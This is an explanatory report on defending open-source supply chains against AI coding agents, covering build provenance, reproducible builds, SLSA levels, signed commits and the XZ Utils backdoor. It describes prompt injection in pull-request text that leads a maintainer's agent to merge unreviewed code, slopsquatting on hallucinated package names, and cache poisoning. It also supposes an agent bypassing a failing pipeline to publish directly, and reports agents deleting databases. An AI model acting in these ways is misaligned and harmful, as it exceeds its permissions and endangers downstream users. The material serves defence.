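# Hardening Software Supply Chains Against Autonomous AI Contributors

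## How open-source code reaches its users and where AI agents enter

Open-source software has source code (the text programmers write) that anyone may read, change and share. Most programs in use today contain a good deal of it. A company that runs an online shop, for example, installs packages to handle dates, encryption and image resizing instead of writing that code itself. Other people maintain these packages, often without pay, and the packages bring in further packages. The software supply chain is the whole sequence of steps from the first edit to the running program. Someone who slips harmful code into one step can reach everyone further along the chain, most of whom have never heard of the project.

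AI agents now take part in this work. An agent is a program that runs on a language model and can edit files, run commands and use online accounts, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Some agents work under close supervision. Autonomous AI contributors are agents that propose, merge or publish code without a person approving each step. Engineers already have four controls against tampering in the supply chain: build provenance, reproducible builds, signed commits and software bills of materials. How much these controls would limit the harm from agents, and how much work they would add for volunteers, depends on where agents act and what goes wrong.

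### One change, from a laptop to an installation

Suppose a small library for reading dates has a bug that makes it reject 29 February. A user with no previous contact with the project copies its repository (the store of its files and their history) to a laptop, corrects the code and records the correction as a commit. Git, the program that most projects use for this, attaches an author's name and a date to the commit. It takes both from the contributor's own machine, so neither is reliable yet. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades the evidence behind source code and packages. Its catalogue of attacks, *Threats & mitigations*, includes an adversary who writes a false author and date into a commit.

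The contributor then opens a pull request, a proposal on a hosting platform such as GitHub that shows the maintainers which lines would change and lets them discuss, accept or refuse the change. The platform records which account sent it, but this doesn't establish who is behind the account. Automated tests usually run before anyone looks at the proposal. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, each pull request has to pass 200 such jobs before a person spends time on it. SLSA calls the contributor at this stage an "untrusted person", meaning someone who may propose and comment on changes but not approve them.

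A maintainer, who has the right to accept changes and release the project, decides whether to approve the correction. The maintainer reads it, perhaps asks for another test, and merges it, which makes it part of the official code. This judgement matters because nobody at the later steps reconsiders whether the change was a good idea. In version 1.2 of its specification, SLSA (2025) extended its rules to cover how source code is written and reviewed. The strictest level requires two trusted people to agree on every change, so a project with one maintainer cannot meet it alone.

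Users seldom install source code directly. A build pipeline, a set of automated jobs usually run on a cloud service, fetches the merged code, tests it and turns it into an installable package. At this stage, users are trusting the build platform, its administrators and every tool that the jobs download. The instructions for the jobs are normally stored in the same repository as the code, so a pull request can change them too. In the SolarWinds attack, one of SLSA's examples, the attackers compromised the build platform and installed a program that added malicious behaviour during each build.

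The finished package goes to a registry, a public service such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) that developers install packages from. A registry is essentially a table of names, and publishing a release points the library's name to the new file. SLSA treats the name as the main thing to protect because users base their expectations on it and rarely inspect the file.

Anyone who can change which code a package name points to controls what users get, and the registry identifies them by a credential. Often this is a long-lived token, which anyone who copies it can use like a password. npm also offers trusted publishing, which lets a particular build pipeline prove its identity and use a short-lived credential instead. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) extended trusted publishing to the labels, such as "latest", that decide which version a user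 gets by default. For projects that still depend on tokens, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced tokens that only let a pipeline submit a version, which a maintainer must then approve for release with two-factor login. In January 2027, npm aims to end direct publishing with tokens that skip this login.

Finally, a person runs an install command, or a server runs one automatically. The installer looks up the package by name, downloads it, and does the same for each dependency, meaning each other package that this one needs. npm's installer used to run any installation script in a package, so a stranger's code could execute before anyone had opened the package. Since version 12, released in July 2026, it skips these scripts unless the developer approves them (Trent, 2026, *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*). The user still relies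 on everyone along the path, and on another set of people for each dependency.

### Four places where an agent can act

The correction to the date library could just as well have come from an agent. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the maintainer Neil (2026) describes how little effort this takes. A person can ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a list of interesting projects, then for problems in them, and then for pull requests that fix the problems, without ever having used the software.

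An agent contributing from outside a project has only the rights of any stranger, and the maintainers may not know that it is an agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, distinguishes agents that use their own bot accounts from those that leave a signature in the commit message, and adds that many work under the developer's identity with no mark. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) assume in their guide for maintainers, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, that any contributor may have used AI and that nobody can be sure of recognising it. SLSA has no category for an outside agent, because it describes an untrusted person as "a human" and includes automation only as a "trusted robot" that the project has authorised.

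Agents also work for maintainers, with access rights. In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) describes projects where teams of agents sort incoming requests, reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them before a person merges the result. One is Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit with over 20 million npm downloads a week, whose backlog had reached more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. tldraw and Flue refuse outside pull requests and have their own agents do the work.

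An agent with permission to merge can do damage without anyone's approval, and an attacker can exploit even the right to review. SLSA warns that someone with a personal account who also controls a robot account with review rights can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. It suggests barring bots from contributing and reviewing, or requiring more human reviews where they do.

An agent can also publish a release of an existing package if it holds a publishing credential or can start the pipeline that holds one. Or it can register a new package under an unused name, with no pull request and no maintainer to review it. npm's staging scheme puts a person between the automation and the release. But a stage-only token still lets its holder move labels such as "latest", as GitHub points out, so an agent with one could probably direct new users to an old version with a known vulnerability.

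At the far end of the path, an agent may choose the dependencies. When a developer asks for a feature, the agent decides which packages the feature needs and installs them, so it can do harm without contributing to any open-source project. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of programming in which people leave most of the coding to an agent, notes that agents also alter build settings with little oversight.

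Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. The survey repeats average rates from an earlier study of at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. That study tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its figures are a poor guide to current agents. The invented names tend to recur, and Aniszczyk and colleagues note that models from different companies consistently produce the same ones. An attacker can therefore register such a name and wait for someone to install the package, which is called slopsquatting.

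A human developer might notice that the package appeared last week, but an agent may leave no time for that. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) warns that an agent may generate malicious code and run it almost simultaneously. One careful check is also not enough, because a dependency with a clean record can turn malicious in a minor update.

### How agents differ from human strangers

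Maintainers have always taken code from people they have never met, some of them careless and a few hostile. Aniszczyk and colleagues hold that AI changes the speed but not the fundamentals of open-source security. That seems right about the kinds of attack, but some of open source's defences relied on contributing being slow. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, from February 2026, recalls that contributors to mailing lists once had to learn a project's customs, format a patch correctly and argue for it. This effort did not guarantee quality, but it filtered out people with no real interest in the project.

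A pull request now takes seconds to generate, but reviewing it takes the maintainer as much effort as before. The sender loses almost nothing if it is refused, and the same agent can try a hundred other projects that afternoon. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

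Agents are also persistent. A human attacker may have to do months of useful work to earn a project's trust, and few people can keep that up for many projects at once. An agent can answer every review comment at any hour and try again after each rejection.

Open-source projects mostly judge strangers by what their accounts have done. SLSA supports pseudonyms because projects care much more about a name's history on the platform than about a legal name. Since October 2026, maintainers can also exempt accounts from GitHub's new limits on open pull requests per user if the accounts have reached a certain age or number of merged changes. Someone running agents can build up both on many accounts by waiting and submitting small, harmless fixes. Age is weak evidence in any case. Neil mentions a contributor with virtually no activity on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before, and an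 account like that would satisfy almost any age rule. Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust, since supply-chain attacks mostly come through people and accounts that a project already trusts.

### Attack, steering and mistakes

A person can direct an agent to find weakly defended projects and plant malicious code in them, and a model might also come to pursue such an aim without being told to. In both cases, the change is meant to cause harm, and the code will probably be written to hide it.

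An honest person's agent can do harm because of something it reads. Language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and they do not reliably keep the two apart. A passage in a bug report or a web page can therefore divert an agent from its task. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) showed that text in a pull request can lead a maintainer's agent to merge the request without reviewing the code, and confirmed this for Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The attacker needs no stolen password, because the agent acts with the maintainer's own permissions.

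Agents also make mistakes. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) cites reports of agents that accidentally wiped databases at Replit and misconfigured cloud systems at Amazon. In open source, the usual mistake is a plausible but flawed fix that someone submits without checking.

A control that works against one of these causes can be useless against another. Allowing only maintainers to merge, and requiring them to log in with two factors, keeps out an attacker's agent that has no maintainer's account. It does not stop a maintainer's assistant that has taken instructions from a stranger's text, because the assistant has legitimate access, or prevent a tired maintainer from merging a flawed change in good faith. A large test suite, by contrast, catches many mistakes, whoever made them, but an attacker can read the tests, which are as public as the rest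 of the project, and write harmful code that passes.

Reviewers cannot always tell whether a flaw is accidental or deliberate. For example, a missing length check looks the same whether an agent forgot it or someone wanted it left out.

### Hashes, signatures and the four controls

The controls rely largely on two operations, one of which is hashing. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The function SHA-256, for instance, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always produces the same bits, and changing a single character produces completely different ones. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. In one of SLSA's examples, an adversary alters a properly built package and uploads it with its original build record. Anyone who computes the package's hash will see that it doesn't match the one in the record.

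The holder of a private key, which is a secret number, can use it to compute a digital signature from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. In another of SLSA's examples, the adversary builds a package from the repository evil/my-package and then edits the build record to name good/my-package, which makes the signature invalid. A valid signature shows that a person or program used the key.

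Each of the four controls produces evidence but blocks nothing by itself. The evidence helps only if a registry, a user or an automated check examines it and rejects what does not match. Aniszczyk and colleagues make the same point about signed packages, which reassure "only when verified".

Build provenance is a signed record of which build system made a package, from which source and by which steps. A user or registry compares it with what they expect for that package. A reproducible build lets an independent party, called a rebuilder, check whether the package matches its source. The project arranges its build so that the same source, in the same specified environment, always gives bit-for-bit identical output. The rebuilder can then repeat the build and compare the hashes.

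Contributors and maintainers can sign their commits, so that the project has evidence of a particular key or identity and doesn't have to rely on a name that anyone could have typed. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, which SLSA compares to the ingredient label on food. Companies use SBOMs mainly to look for components with known vulnerabilities or unsuitable licences.

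## Does the package match its source? Build provenance and reproducible builds

A user who installs the date library gets a file from npm and can read the project's source code on GitHub, but nothing in the file proves it was built from that code. The publisher could have built it from different code. In the Great Suspender case, one of SLSA's historical examples, an attacker published software that did not come from its supposed source.

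Build provenance and reproducible builds both try to establish whether a package matches its source. Provenance relies on the build platform's own record of the build, while reproducible builds rely on other people repeating it.

### How a pipeline makes a provenance record

On npm, most of the work happens inside the release job, and *Details on npm provenance* describes it step by step. Suppose the date library builds its releases on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running pipelines. The job's instructions are in a file that GitHub calls a workflow.

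The job first requests an identity token from GitHub to prove what it is. The token is a short-lived message, signed by GitHub, that identifies the repository, the workflow and the version of the code. It follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), the standard behind "log in with Google" buttons. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, any workflow in a repository can request a token if its file grants the permission, but a job from one workflow can't impersonate a job from another. A pull request from a stranger's copy of the repository normally can't get a token, except through the `pull_request_target` trigger, which PyPI calls "fundamentally dangerous by design".

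npm's command-line tool then creates a pair of keys for this one release. It sends the public key and the identity token to Sigstore, a free public signing service, along with proof that it holds the private key. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and returns a certificate that links the public key to the repository and workflow. The certificate expires after 10 minutes.

Next, the tool writes the provenance record using in-toto, a framework for signed statements about the steps in a supply chain. Each in-toto statement has a subject, which is a file identified by its hash, and a predicate, which holds the claims about that file. The tool signs the statement, uploads it to Rekor (Sigstore's public log), and deletes the keys. Maintainers therefore have no long-lived signing key that an agent working on their laptop could steal.

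Rekor is append-only, so Sigstore can add entries but not change or remove old ones. A user who checks the package long after the certificate has expired can therefore see from the log entry that the tool signed while the certificate was still valid. The public logs also help to expose fraud. If an attacker compromised the identity system, Fulcio might issue certificates that it shouldn't, but Sigstore's *Security model* points out that such a certificate is useless until it appears in a public log, where the project could find it. This requires someone to monitor the log, which a volunteer maintainer may well not do.

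### An example record

Brian DeHamer of GitHub included a complete record for a test package in *feat: SLSA 1.0 provenance statement*, the pull request that updated npm's tool to the current record format. The table shortens the hashes in DeHamer (2023) and explains each field using SLSA's definition of the format.

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| subject | dummy-provenance, version 1.0.0-5413135963.1, SHA-512 hash beginning f5a4afe1 | The package file that the record describes |
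| buildType | GitHub Actions workflow, version 1 | How to interpret the other fields |
| externalParameters | Repository npm/provenance-tests, branch bdehamer/slsa-1, workflow publish-with-provenance.yml | Inputs that someone outside the platform chose |
| internalParameters | Event workflow_dispatch, plus ID numbers for the repository and its owner | Values that the platform set |
| resolvedDependencies | Git commit beginning 8391d397 | The exact source code, and any other files the build fetched, if known |
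| builder.id | GitHub-hosted runner | The build platform that users have to trust |
| invocationId | Run 5413135963, attempt 1 | Where to find the logs of this build |

SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted, so users need to compare them with what they expect. In this case, someone who expects releases from the project's main branch should reject the package, because it came from a developer's own branch. The builder.id field represents everything that users trust without checking, including the platform's hardware and staff.

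The list of dependencies contains only the source commit. Most builds also download libraries and tools, any of which could alter the result. SLSA requires only a "best effort" to list them, even at its highest build level, so a compromised build tool might be missing from the record.

No field in the record identifies a person. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that hosts SLSA, treats authenticating humans and determining their intent as out of scope in *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023). The event workflow_dispatch means that the job was started on request rather than by, say, a push of new code. An agent with the right permission can start it as easily as a maintainer can, and the two records would look the same.

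### What the registry and the user check

npm checks the record before it accepts the package. It verifies the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and compares the package's name, version and hash with those in the record. It also confirms that the build ran on a cloud-hosted machine from a public repository, and that this is the repository named in the package's own description.

npm also rejects a record that disagrees with its certificate. The tool that makes the record runs inside the job and reads many of the values from environment variables, which a malicious build step could change. The build step can't rewrite the values in the certificate, because they come from GitHub's identity token. If everything matches, npm signs a statement that it accepted the package and puts that statement in Rekor as well, so that outsiders can hold the registry accountable for it.

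On the user's machine, npm's audit command repeats the signature and hash checks. These show that the record is authentic, but an attacker can also get an authentic record by building a malicious package from their own repository. So the user also has to know which repository the package should come from. Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* gives an example for GitHub's command-line program. The user enters the expected repository and workflow, and the verification tool compares them with the certificate.

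Nobody will do this by hand for several hundred dependencies, so OpenSSF recommends that registries compare each release with the one before. If a package has had provenance and a new version lacks it or comes from a different repository, the registry should refuse the new version unless the maintainers announced the change in advance. This rule would stop a thief who uses a stolen password to upload a package from a laptop. It would also stop an agent that bypasses the pipeline and publishes directly, whether on an attacker's instructions or because the pipeline was failing and the agent looked for another way to finish its task.

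### Trusted publishing uses the same token

With trusted publishing, the identity token also replaces a password. On PyPI, a maintainer first registers a specific repository and workflow as the project's publisher. At release time, the job sends its identity token to PyPI. If the token matches a registration, PyPI returns an upload token that works for 15 minutes, according to PyPI's guide. Trusted publishing is separate from provenance, although npm now produces a provenance record automatically when a public project uses trusted publishing from GitHub Actions or GitLab.

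The project no longer has a long-lived password that could leak, but the job still holds a valid token while it runs, and any code running inside the job can access it. npm's documentation wrongly describes these tokens as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused". In May 2026, attackers extracted one from the memory of a release job at TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and used it to publish malicious packages.

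PyPI's more realistic advice is that maintainers should treat a trusted publisher like a password and prevent any code they would not trust with that password from starting the release workflow. Pull requests that change the release workflow, or a script it runs, are more dangerous than others because they can give their author the power to publish. An agent might include such a change among many harmless ones. PyPI also warns that anyone who can commit to the repository without approval can change which event starts the workflow.

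To limit this, PyPI recommends splitting the release into two jobs. The first builds the package, using whatever third-party tools it needs, and has no access to the token. The second, which is very short, has the token and only uploads the finished file. Maintainers can also require a person to approve each run of the second job. PyPI also warns that trusted publishers belong to projects, so removing an account from a project does not remove the publishers that the account registered. Maintainers could easily overlook this after an agent has misbehaved.

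### The SLSA build levels

A provenance record is more trustworthy if it is harder to forge. SLSA grades this difficulty in build levels from 0 to 3, with no requirements at Level 0.

At Level 1, the project builds its packages consistently and the platform produces a record, possibly unsigned, of each build. The record is enough to catch honest mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the official repository, but anyone can forge it.

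Level 2 requires a hosted build service that creates and signs the provenance record, and users have to check the signature. An attacker can then no longer alter the package undetected after the build, because its hash would not match the one in the record. According to SLSA, npm's provenance reaches this level. The signed record helps against impostor packages, since an attacker can't produce one that points to a repository they don't control.

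SLSA says that forging a Level 2 record "may be easy" for someone who can influence the build, but that the level should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who might be fired. This deterrent works poorly against AI agents, which have no job or savings to lose. The person running an agent may also be anonymous and in another country.

Level 3 is meant to work even if someone in the project is hostile. The platform has to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key out of reach of the code being built. SLSA recommends this level for most software releases and says forging a record would take an exploit "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". That judgement dates from when finding such exploits took rare human skill, and will probably need revising as AI models get better at finding vulnerabilities.

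### How Level 3 isolates a build

Many pipelines cache downloaded packages and intermediate build results so that later jobs start faster. Suppose an agent opens a pull request on the date library, and a badly configured test job runs a script from the pull request with access to the project's main cache. The script replaces a library in the cache with a malicious copy. The next release job restores that copy and builds it into the package. The official source code has not changed, and the provenance record correctly identifies it, but the package contains the attacker's code. A Level 3 platform must prevent this attack, which is called cache poisoning. The output of a build must be the same whether or not it uses the cache.

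The signing key needs protection for a similar reason. A build runs scripts from the project and its dependencies, and if those scripts can read the key, an attacker who slips in a script can read it too. At Level 3, the key stays in the control plane, a separate part of the platform that the build steps cannot reach. The control plane must also generate or verify almost every field of the record. npm's tool does not meet this standard because it creates the key and signs the record inside the job.

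A build must also not influence later builds. If a machine runs one job after another, the first can leave behind an altered compiler that the next one uses, so a Level 3 platform sets up a fresh environment for each build. It must also prevent simultaneous builds from tampering with each other, for example by changing each other's memory.

GitHub has since fixed part of the cache problem. Under its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), jobs that outsiders can start in the context of the main branch can read the shared cache but no longer write to it. This covers jobs triggered by pull_request_target and by issue comments, which some projects use to call an agent. A stranger who hijacks such an agent with a malicious comment can therefore no longer use its job to poison the release cache.

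However, jobs that run on pushes to the main branch can still write to the cache, so a merged change or a compromised dependency that such a job installs could poison it. npm's sample workflow takes the simpler precaution of turning off package caching, with the comment "never use caching in release builds".

To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project has to move its build into a reusable workflow, a shared set of instructions that many repositories can call. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* explains that this can isolate the build from the workflow that calls it. The date library's workflow would call the shared workflow, which would build the package from a particular commit and sign the record. A malicious change to the library's workflow could no longer alter the build instructions or forge the record, and users could check that the expected shared workflow had built the package.

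Whoever controls the shared workflow can affect every project that uses it. SLSA acknowledges that the root of trust "moves rather than disappears". In a company, this may be worthwhile, because a security team can guard one workflow more easily than 500. A volunteer who works alone has to rely on a workflow that strangers maintain or write their own, and if the same account controls both the workflow's repository and the project's, anyone who takes over that account controls both. Letting an agent merge changes to the shared workflow is also a bad idea, since one mistake would affect every project at once.

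Even when Level 3 works perfectly, it only ensures that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". If the build instructions include downloading a program from an attacker's website, the platform will download it.

### Reproducible builds and the people who check them

Users who rely on provenance must still trust the build platform. Reproducible builds reduce the need for that trust because rebuilders can build the package from source themselves and compare hashes. But if even one bit differs, the hashes do not match, and someone has to find out why.

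Most differences are harmless. Many tools write the current date and time into the files they make, so building the same code twice gives two different packages. Others record the folder where the build ran, which might contain the developer's username. Some process files in the order the disk returns them, which varies between machines. Language and time-zone settings can change how a tool sorts words or writes dates. Running several tasks at once can change the order of the results, and some tools insert random identifiers. Different compiler versions can produce different machine code from the same source.

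Projects remove these differences one at a time. They can sort the files first, use a fixed folder name and tell their tools to use the date of the last commit instead of the current time. They also have to pin the exact version of every tool and library. If the provenance record does not list everything the original build downloaded, someone repeating the build a year later may get newer versions and a different result.

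A rebuilder starts with the published package and finds, ideally from the provenance record, the commit it supposedly came from. It recreates the build environment, runs the build on its own machines and compares the hashes. If they match, the rebuilder can publish a signed statement saying so. If they don't, a person usually has to compare the two packages file by file to see whether the difference is just a timestamp or something more serious. Volunteers run rebuilders for the Linux distributions Debian and Arch Linux.

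Rebuilders can also offer their own copies for people to install. SLSA notes that a poisoned cache in the original pipeline does not affect these copies, because the rebuilder never uses that pipeline. This works even if the build isn't reproducible, but the user then has to trust the rebuilder instead of the project's pipeline and has no second result to compare with.

SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds at any level, partly because some software is hard to build reproducibly. It accepts them as one way to meet its requirements if independent platforms confirm each other's results.

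### What more rebuilders add

Suppose that an attacker has a chance p of controlling any one builder, that the builders are independent of each other, and that a user installs a package only if all n builders produce the same hash. To get a malicious package through, the attacker has to control every one of them, and the chance of that is

p × p × ... × p = p^n.

If p is 10%, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, the chance falls from 10% with one builder to 1% with two and 0.1% with three.

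If all three builders must agree, an attacker who controls just one can block a release by reporting a false mismatch. The chance that the attacker controls at least one is 27% (1 − 0.9^3). Users could instead accept a package when any two of the three agree, but an attacker would then need only two to get a malicious package accepted. The chance of this is 3p^2(1 − p) + p^3, or 2.8%, which is 28 times higher than under the stricter rule.

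None of this helps if the source code is malicious. Every honest builder then produces the same malicious package, and all the hashes match. If s is the chance that the source contains something harmful, the user's total risk under the strict rule is

s + (1 − s)p^n.

With s at 1% and p at 10%, the risk is 10.9% with one builder, 1.1% with three, and 1% with ten. Adding builders shrinks only the second term, so once there are a few, nearly all the remaining risk is in the source. Agents that contribute code affect s, which rebuilding cannot change.

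The formula also assumes that rebuilders are independent, but real ones tend to have a lot in common. SLSA gives the example of rebuilders that all run the same pipeline software. If that software has a flaw that an attacker can trigger by requesting a build, one attack works on all of them. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a flaw. The risk from compromised builders is then about 2.1%, roughly 21 times the p^n estimate, and adding a hundred more rebuilders would not bring it below 2%.

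Rebuilders also share compilers. In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, and into new copies of itself, with no sign in any source code. If rebuilders start from the same infected compiler, their results would all match despite the backdoor. Several rebuilders might also come to use the same AI model to maintain their build scripts, and text that misleads the model in one place would probably mislead it in the others.

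### The XZ Utils backdoor

The backdoor in XZ Utils, the best-known attempt to plant one in open-source software, shows where each kind of comparison works and where it fails. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that almost every Linux system includes. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project and became a maintainer who could publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained the backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a particular private key run commands on a server through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ and reported the backdoor on 29 March. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but few of the systems that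 people rely on.

The attacker had split the backdoor into two parts. The larger part, which included the compiled code, was in the public repository, inside two files that looked like test data and did nothing on their own. A compression tool needs test files, including damaged ones, and nobody can tell by reading a damaged compressed file whether it hides malicious code.

The other part was a few lines in a build script, build-to-host.m4. Jia Tan put these lines only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Linux distributions download and build. When a distribution built its package, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into the XZ library. Anyone who built directly from the repository got a library without the hidden code.

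The extra lines would have shown up if someone had regenerated the archive from the repository and compared it with the released one. But at the time, such archives normally contained files that were not in the repository. Projects like XZ add long, machine-written configuration scripts so that users don't need the tools that generate them, and the added files often include a harmless version of build-to-host.m4. A simple comparison would have shown thousands of lines of legitimate differences. To isolate the malicious lines, the reviewer would have had to use the same tool versions as the maintainer, which amounts to making the archive itself reproducible.

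Rebuilding Debian's package would not have exposed the backdoor. Debian built the package from the release archive, so a rebuilder would have started from the same archive and produced the same backdoored package, bit for bit. This is the case in which all n builders agree on a malicious package. SLSA classes an archive of source code as a package, because somebody made it from something else, so the archive needs provenance of its own. A rebuilder that followed this rule would have started from the repository, and its library would not have matched Debian's.

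The test files were the same in the repository and in the archive, so comparing the two could not have revealed them. When Jia Tan replaced the files in March, he wrote in the commit message that the originals came from random data on one machine and that the new ones used a fixed starting value to make them reproducible. But nobody else had the program that supposedly generated them. If the project had required that program to be in the repository, anyone could have run it and seen that it did not produce these files.

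Jia Tan also made a smaller change that no comparison would have caught. XZ can use Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. One of the project's two build systems tests whether Landlock is available by compiling a few lines of code. Jia Tan added a full stop to those lines, so they never compiled, and the build treated Landlock as missing and left the protection out. Because the full stop was in the public repository, all copies of the source and all builds matched, and only someone reading the change could have found it.

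Provenance would have made the attack harder but not impossible. If distributions had accepted only archives that a hosted pipeline built from the repository, Jia Tan could not have added the build script privately. According to SLSA, the framework can help against a malicious producer in this way, by forcing the harmful behaviour into public source code, where people may discover it. But Jia Tan was a maintainer and could have committed the script to the repository. Others could then have noticed it, though they had already missed the test files and the full stop.

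### A bad change that a maintainer merged

Suppose an agent submits a fix to the date library that handles 29 February correctly but crashes on some dates before 1970. The tests don't cover those dates, and the maintainer approves the change. The pipeline builds it, and the provenance record lists the right repository, workflow and commit. Three independent rebuilders get the same hash. The provenance record and matching hashes show that the package was built faithfully from the flawed code. Both checks would also pass if the agent had hidden a backdoor in the change.

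SLSA explicitly excludes code quality from its scope. Its rules on review are in a separate Source Track, and the build levels do not assess the source.

The provenance record becomes more useful once someone has found a bad change, because it lists the exact commit behind each release. The maintainer can then work out which versions contain the change and warn their users. If an agent turns out to have been compromised for a month, the maintainer can use the record to find every package that includes the agent's commits, which they may otherwise have to guess.

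Neither build provenance nor reproducible builds can trace code back to the agent that wrote it. SLSA defines source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and does not trace its origin any further. Code that an agent wrote and merged without anyone reading it doesn't fit this definition, but a build platform will still accept it.

A rebuilder also could not repeat the agent's work. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request tends to give different code each time. Turning off the randomness often doesn't fix this, because the servers may group requests differently between runs, which changes the rounding in the calculations and sometimes the text. The company that runs the model may also have replaced it by the time anyone tries.

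Once an agent has committed its code, the text is fixed and a build from it can be reproducible. If a project lets a model write or edit code during the build, two honest builders would get different packages, and nobody could tell whether tampering caused the difference. The project can avoid this by having the agent commit its output first and building only from that commit, which also lets a maintainer read the code before release.

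## Who wrote and who approved the change? Signed commits, review records and disclosure of AI use

Provenance and rebuilding don't catch bad source code, so someone in the project has to catch it before merging. It helps to know who wrote the change and who else has approved it. Signed commits, review records and labels for AI-written code can give better evidence of this than the names in Git's own records.

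### Author, committer and signer

A Git commit is a short text containing a hash that covers all the project's files at that moment, the hash of the previous commit, a message and the names of an author and a committer. The author wrote the change, and the committer recorded it in its present form. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that a stranger sent by email. Both names come from settings on the local machine, and GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* warns that this makes it hard to be confident who made a commit. A person can pass off their own work as Copilot's by copying the name and email address from one of its commits, and an agent can just as easily commit in a maintainer's name.

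To sign a commit, the contributor's machine computes a signature over the commit's text with a private key, and Git stores the signature in the commit. Because the text includes the hashes of the files and of the previous commit, any later change to the code, the message or the earlier history makes the signature invalid. The signer is whoever controls the key, and Git doesn't require the signer to be the author or the committer.

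GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes three ways to sign commits. SSH keys are the simplest, since many developers already have one for logging in and can register it for signing too. GPG, an older encryption program, takes more effort to set up, but its keys can expire and their owners can revoke them. S/MIME certificates usually come from an employer.

Sigstore's Gitsign tool offers a fourth way to sign commits, using the same kind of short-lived certificate as npm's provenance. The contributor logs in with an existing account, such as Google, and receives a certificate for the account's email address. Sigstore's own tools accept these commits, but GitHub shows them as unverified because it checks certificates against the list that Mozilla's browsers use, which doesn't include Sigstore's certificate authority.

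### What "Verified" means on GitHub

GitHub marks a commit as "Verified" if the signature matches a key on the committer's account, but it does not check who owns the account. Anyone can open a free account, upload a key and get the badge within minutes, so a sock puppet account (one that poses as an independent person) can have it too.

GitHub normally puts no label on unsigned commits, so a missing signature is easy to overlook. If a contributor turns on "vigilant mode", GitHub labels every unsigned commit in their name "Unverified". It also labels a commit "Partially verified" if it names the contributor as author but someone else signed it, because the contributor may never have agreed to it. Maintainers can require signatures on a branch, and GitHub then rejects any commit without a valid one.

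Merging often removes the contributor's signature. If a maintainer chooses "rebase and merge", GitHub rewrites the commits and can't sign them again, because it doesn't have the contributor's key. If the maintainer squashes the pull request into one new commit on the website, GitHub signs that commit with its own key.

SLSA recommends squashing because an attacker can submit a malicious commit followed by another that undoes it. The reviewer sees no harmful lines in the combined change, but unless the commits are squashed, the malicious version stays in the project's history, where the attacker may later trick someone into using it. After squashing, however, the signature on the official branch shows only that GitHub made the commit for someone logged in to a certain account, and an agent working in a maintainer's browser would get the same signature.

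### How coding agents sign and label their work

Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, appears as the author of its commits, and the person who gave it the task appears as co-author. Since March 2026, each commit also links to a log of the agent's session, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that the agent signs all its commits. Until then, it could not contribute to projects that required signed commits.

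Agents on a developer's own computer are harder to identify. By default, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool commits under the developer's name, though *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (2026) shows how to give it a separate one. Codex can add itself as co-author in the commit message, but users can turn this off with an empty setting, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Claude Code users can also change the attribution in commits and pull requests, and the example in Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* leaves the pull request attribution blank.

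If the developer has configured Git to sign all commits, Git will normally sign the agent's commits with the developer's key. GitHub then shows them as verified commits by the developer, and nothing in the signatures distinguishes them from commits the developer wrote.

Researchers have the same difficulty. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) points out that the co-author line was the only way to find Claude Code's pull requests for AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. All 458 Claude Code pull requests in the dataset have this line because any without it would have been left out.

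### What signatures are still good for

Some developers keep their signing key on a small USB device that signs only when someone touches it. An agent can't touch the device, so the signature is evidence that a person was present. But an agent that makes forty small commits in an afternoon needs forty touches, and most people would soon stop looking at what they were signing.

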